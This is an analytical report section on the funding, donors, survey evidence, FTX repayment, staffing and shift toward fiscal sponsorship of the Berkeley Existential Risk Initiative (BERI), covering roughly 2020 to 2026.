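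## Who paid for the rest of the program, did it help, and how has it changed?

Most of BERI's collaborators cost far less than MATS. In BERI's 2023 tax filing, the charity split its program spending three ways:

| Program | Spending in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | $3,722,621 | 60% |
| Main university collaborations | $2,262,810 | 36% |
| Trial university collaborations | $220,664 | 4% |

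BERI's totals suggest that it took on at least 16 groups that year. If so, and if it counted them all as trials, it spent an average of less than $14,000 on each. Groups that applied by the August deadline had only a few months to ask for anything. BERI described the trials as smaller and more exploratory than its main collaborations, and the spending fits that description.

### Money for the program itself

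Open Philanthropy made three grants that BERI could use to run or expand the whole program. The first, in January 2020, was $150,000 for starting new collaborations. Good Ventures lists another $100,000 in general support in 2022. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 cohort.

The three grants total $320,000 over almost four years. BERI's management costs in 2023 alone were about $353,000, not counting grant money it returned to a donor. BERI therefore needed other funding to cover its management costs, such as the share of the Long-Term Future Fund's SERI grant meant for core operations.

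At the end of 2023, BERI had $6.1 million in net assets, but donors had restricted $5.4 million of that to particular purposes. That left less than $700,000 for everything else, including trial groups that no donor had chosen to support.

General support has since become easier to find. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $549,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz for 2026, which is more than Open Philanthropy's three grants combined.

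### Money for one group

Donors gave about ten times as much for particular groups, even excluding SERI, MATS and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. CHAI, BERI's oldest partner, received the most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $248,000 for CHAI from Tallinn and $250,000 from McCaleb. Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing power for CHAI's interns.

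The Future of Life Institute was a third donor to the CHAI collaboration. Its *2023 grants* (2023) includes the collaboration, and Grantable lists a $365,000 payment for it in 2024.

Some donors split their support between BERI and a university, as they had with SERI and Stanford. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025) describes two grants totaling $380,800 for the Existential Risk Laboratory, which runs a summer research fellowship for students. Of that total, $244,728 was for the university and $136,072 was for BERI.

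Open Philanthropy (2024) did the same with work on AI standards and on frameworks for managing AI risks, recommending $713,000 to BERI and a separate grant to CLTC at Berkeley for related work. Anthony Barrett, the policy analyst BERI had hired to work with CLTC, was BERI's highest-paid employee in 2023, at $204,787 including benefits. The grant probably pays for work like his. Tallinn also supported CLTC. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund Recommendations* lists him as the source of a $141,000 recommendation for CLTC's work with BERI.

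| Date | Source | Group or work supported | Amount to BERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | FHI | $495,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, AI governance | $253,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CHAI | $498,000 |
| April 2022 | Good Ventures | David Krueger | $40,000 |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | CHAI interns | $500,000 |
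| 2023 or 2024 | Future of Life Institute | CHAI | $365,000 |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI risk management and standards | $713,000 |
| After March 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | $30,000 |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CLTC | $141,000 |
| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | $136,072 |

These total about $3.2 million, and CHAI accounts for 43% of it. The FHI figure combines $478,000 from Tallinn with $17,000 from McCaleb. The $40,000 for Krueger may be an early version of the $140,050 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the same collaboration, or it may be a separate grant.

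The amounts vary widely. The Algorithmic Alignment Group, where Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study how people and AI systems interact, was to get $10,000 a year, enough for subscriptions and a little contract work, while the AI standards grant could pay several salaries.

Tax records list some of these donations under other names, because wealthy people often give through another charity. In 2021 Founders Pledge paid BERI $1,596,000 for a list of purposes that includes all five collaborations the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended to Tallinn that year. Those five recommendations total $1,349,000. The remaining $247,000 would cover the only other item on the list, a program for machine learning research engineers. Tallinn therefore very likely paid the full recommended amount through Founders Pledge.

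### What the collaborators said

The best evidence that BERI's help made a difference is an anonymous survey it ran in January 2022. BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. BERI favored people it had helped recently, including 47 it had helped in 2021, and added some who had worked closely with it before then. Twenty-eight people (48%) replied.

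On average, respondents reported that 35% of the projects BERI helped with would probably not have happened otherwise. Another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's own time or effort. The remaining 11% would presumably have gone about as well without BERI.

BERI also asked what share of projects it had made slower or more difficult, and reported an average of 1%. Only 23 people answered this question. Twenty-two of them said zero and one said 20%, so the average was

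(22 × 0% + 1 × 20%) / 23 ≈ 0.9%,

which BERI rounded up. The 1% is thus one person's estimate spread over everyone who answered. If that person had done five projects with BERI, it represents a single project that went badly.

All the averages give each person equal weight, however many projects they had, a problem BERI itself pointed out. If a lab said that 10% of its 20 projects depended on BERI, and a student said that their only project did, the average answer would be 55%, even though only three of the 21 projects, or 14%, depended on BERI. The true share could also be higher than the average if the groups with the most projects relied on BERI the most.

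The 35% may be too high, because people who had got little from BERI had less reason to fill in a survey about it. If none of the 30 people who didn't reply had a project that depended on BERI, the figure would fall to 17%, which would still be a good result for a service that often consists of paying invoices.

Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without BERI. A researcher who has dealt with a university purchasing office can probably judge fairly well whether BERI saved time. Whether a project would never have happened is harder to judge, since a determined researcher might have found another donor or another way to pay. The 54% is therefore more trustworthy than the 35%. Both answers came from people who were getting free services from BERI, which was asking the questions, and anonymity only partly removes the temptation to answer favorably.

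The written comments were mostly positive, and most of the criticism came from people who wanted more of BERI's help. BERI published ten answers about what people liked and four about what they disliked, and left out one comment that it could not make anonymous. Of the four who answered about dislikes, one could think of nothing, one wished there were more of BERI, one said its advice was sometimes wrong, and one disliked losing its help after leaving a group.

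None of this measures whether the projects reduced existential risk. The survey counted every project equally, whether it was a conference that went smoothly or an important piece of research.

BERI does not appear to have published a later survey. In July 2023, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* still referred applicants to its "recent collaborator survey results", then 18 months old. The survey therefore covers BERI when it was much smaller and most of the trial groups had not yet joined.

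### A second employee and many more groups

BERI had 22 collaborations by July 2022, when it advertised for a deputy director. That was eight more than in January, which fits the estimate that eight joined in 2022, since the year's application round had closed three weeks before the advertisement. Bernath wrote that the deputy director would be the first person hired in three years to help run BERI itself.

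Elizabeth Cooper took the job around April 2023. By January 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups, according to *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*.

BERI had a core staff of two but reported 30 employees for 2023, nearly all of whom worked inside a research group or on MATS. The filing lists the six best paid: Barrett, two machine learning engineers, the two directors of MATS, and Bernath, who ran BERI. Bernath earned the least of the six, at $141,933.

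In October 2024 Cooper described how she spent her time at BERI, which tracks its staff's hours closely. Over the previous year, she had spent 35% of her time on direct support of university collaborations, including check-in calls, hiring, payments and purchases, 23% on general management and 15% on finance. In one two-week period she had logged 80 separate entries, ranging from one minute to two and a half hours.

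In a 40-hour week, 35% is 14 hours, or about 23 minutes for each of the 37 groups, in addition to whatever time Bernath gave them. Such a service works only if most groups ask for little most of the time. Cooper estimated that about half of the work at BERI was unplanned, including requests from collaborators, so a few large requests in the same week could easily leave too little time for the rest.

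### The FTX money

During this growth, the bankruptcy managers of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, tried to recover money it had given away. This was a problem for many charities in the field. According to the EA Forum entry on BERI, the organization had received $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm, by July 2022.

In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Cooper shared the news on the EA Forum because other people there might face similar claims.

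The amount may have been larger than $100,000. BERI's 2023 tax filing lists an expense of $389,745 for "return of grant funds", without the donor's name. BERI's debts also rose by about $650,000 during 2023 and fell back in 2024, which would fit if BERI recorded the FTX repayment in one year and paid it in the next. If the whole $389,745 was FTX money, BERI gave back more than it had received from all three of Open Philanthropy's grants for the program. The repayment does not seem to have cut into the program much, since BERI's unrestricted assets fell by only $27,516 that year.

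### The 2024 goals and the change of leadership

BERI had ended its annual reports with predictions for the following year. In January 2024 it also published goals, saying it wanted to challenge itself and be more accountable.

BERI has been much less open about its results. When it last updated the donor list on its *Transparency* page, in July 2025, the page still had no annual report for 2024. In spring 2026, BERI published "Coming Up for Air", its first blog post in nearly two years. The post reviews the organization's history, but it is a late substitute for a yearly report that readers could compare with BERI's goals.

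In 2024, BERI's revenue fell by 21% to $5.8 million, while its spending rose by 9% to $7.6 million. The $1.8 million deficit looks worse than it was because some of the spending was money BERI had been holding for MATS Research. According to Siviq, a database of nonprofit tax filings, BERI passed $1,521,400 to MATS that year, mostly from those held funds. It also gave $250,000 each to Stanford and to the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. BERI recorded the Stanford payment only as a "sub grant award", so it is unclear whether it was for SERI.

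Bernath was still executive director when the 2023 tax filing was signed on November 11, 2024, but Cooper, her deputy, was already looking for her own replacement, with applications due that month. By 2026 Cooper was executive director and BERI was advertising for a deputy again, this time someone who could run the organization within one to two years. Either the first search failed or the person it found didn't stay. Having only one experienced manager is a serious weakness for a charity on which more than a hundred projects depend, and BERI calls the new job "an explicit succession position" in its April 2026 update.

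### From university help to fiscal sponsorship

On an earlier version of its home page, BERI described working with university research groups as its "primary focus". On the 2026 version, it lists "fiscally sponsored projects" alongside university collaborations and says it supports policy work and education as well as research.

A university lab can use its university's accounts department and lawyers, while a fiscally sponsored project may have neither. BERI has to hold such a project's money, sign its contracts, pay its people and answer to the tax authorities for what it does. The new deputy director will therefore need to manage a budget for each project, negotiate grants, and deal with intellectual property and the employment rules of several countries. BERI says the job covers what would be five or six roles at a larger organization.

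MATS had already moved BERI far in this direction. In 2023, MATS accounted for 60% of BERI's program spending, and BERI employed MATS's directors. When MATS left in 2024, BERI had the experience and systems to support others in the same way. BERI says it is hiring because demand for operational support is growing.

BERI still does the older kind of work, much like the help it planned for CHAI in 2017. In April 2026 it was recruiting an assistant for Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory at Princeton, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The job would last six months at first, and an extension depended on raising more money.

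The open trial rounds seem to have stopped after 2023. The deputy director's duties include evaluating "promising new projects and partnerships", which suggests that BERI now considers new partners throughout the year. That would suit fiscal sponsorship, since a project that needs a legal entity to operate under may not be able to wait for a yearly deadline. It would also favor people who already know BERI or one of its donors.

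### Why the new totals can't be compared with the old ones

In April 2026 BERI had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. This is about three times the 37 university groups it had in January 2024, but the newer figure seems to include sponsored projects with no university. If the deputy director spends 35% of a 40-hour week on direct support, as BERI expects, each collaboration would get about seven minutes of that time a week on average. BERI plans to hire several more people within a year.

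The home page also gives a total of more than 150 "groups and projects supported", which appears to cover all those BERI has helped since 2017, including those that have left. Further down, one copy of the page gives the number of groups BERI has supported as "over 115" in one sentence and "over 105" in an otherwise identical one, probably because BERI updated only one of them.

BERI's published totals do not show that its help for researchers grew more than fivefold. In July 2023 BERI said it had provided more than $6 million in administrative and operational support to university groups since 2017. In 2026 it reported more than $33 million in "program spending" over a period about three years longer.

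Most of the difference comes from what BERI counted. Its tax filings show total spending of $16.7 million by the end of 2022, well before it announced the $6 million. BERI had given much of the rest to other charities during its years as a grantmaker, and some to MATS. By the end of 2024 the total was $31.2 million, including overhead. BERI could hardly reach $33 million in program spending without counting its early grants, MATS and the sponsored projects.

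A fairer comparison would leave those out. BERI spent about $2.5 million on its main and trial university collaborations in 2023. If it kept that up through 2025, its support for university groups since 2017 would have reached roughly $12 million, double the 2023 figure but only about a third of the $33 million. BERI also reported more than $8.26 million "in grants" for 2025 but did not say whether it had received or given out that money.
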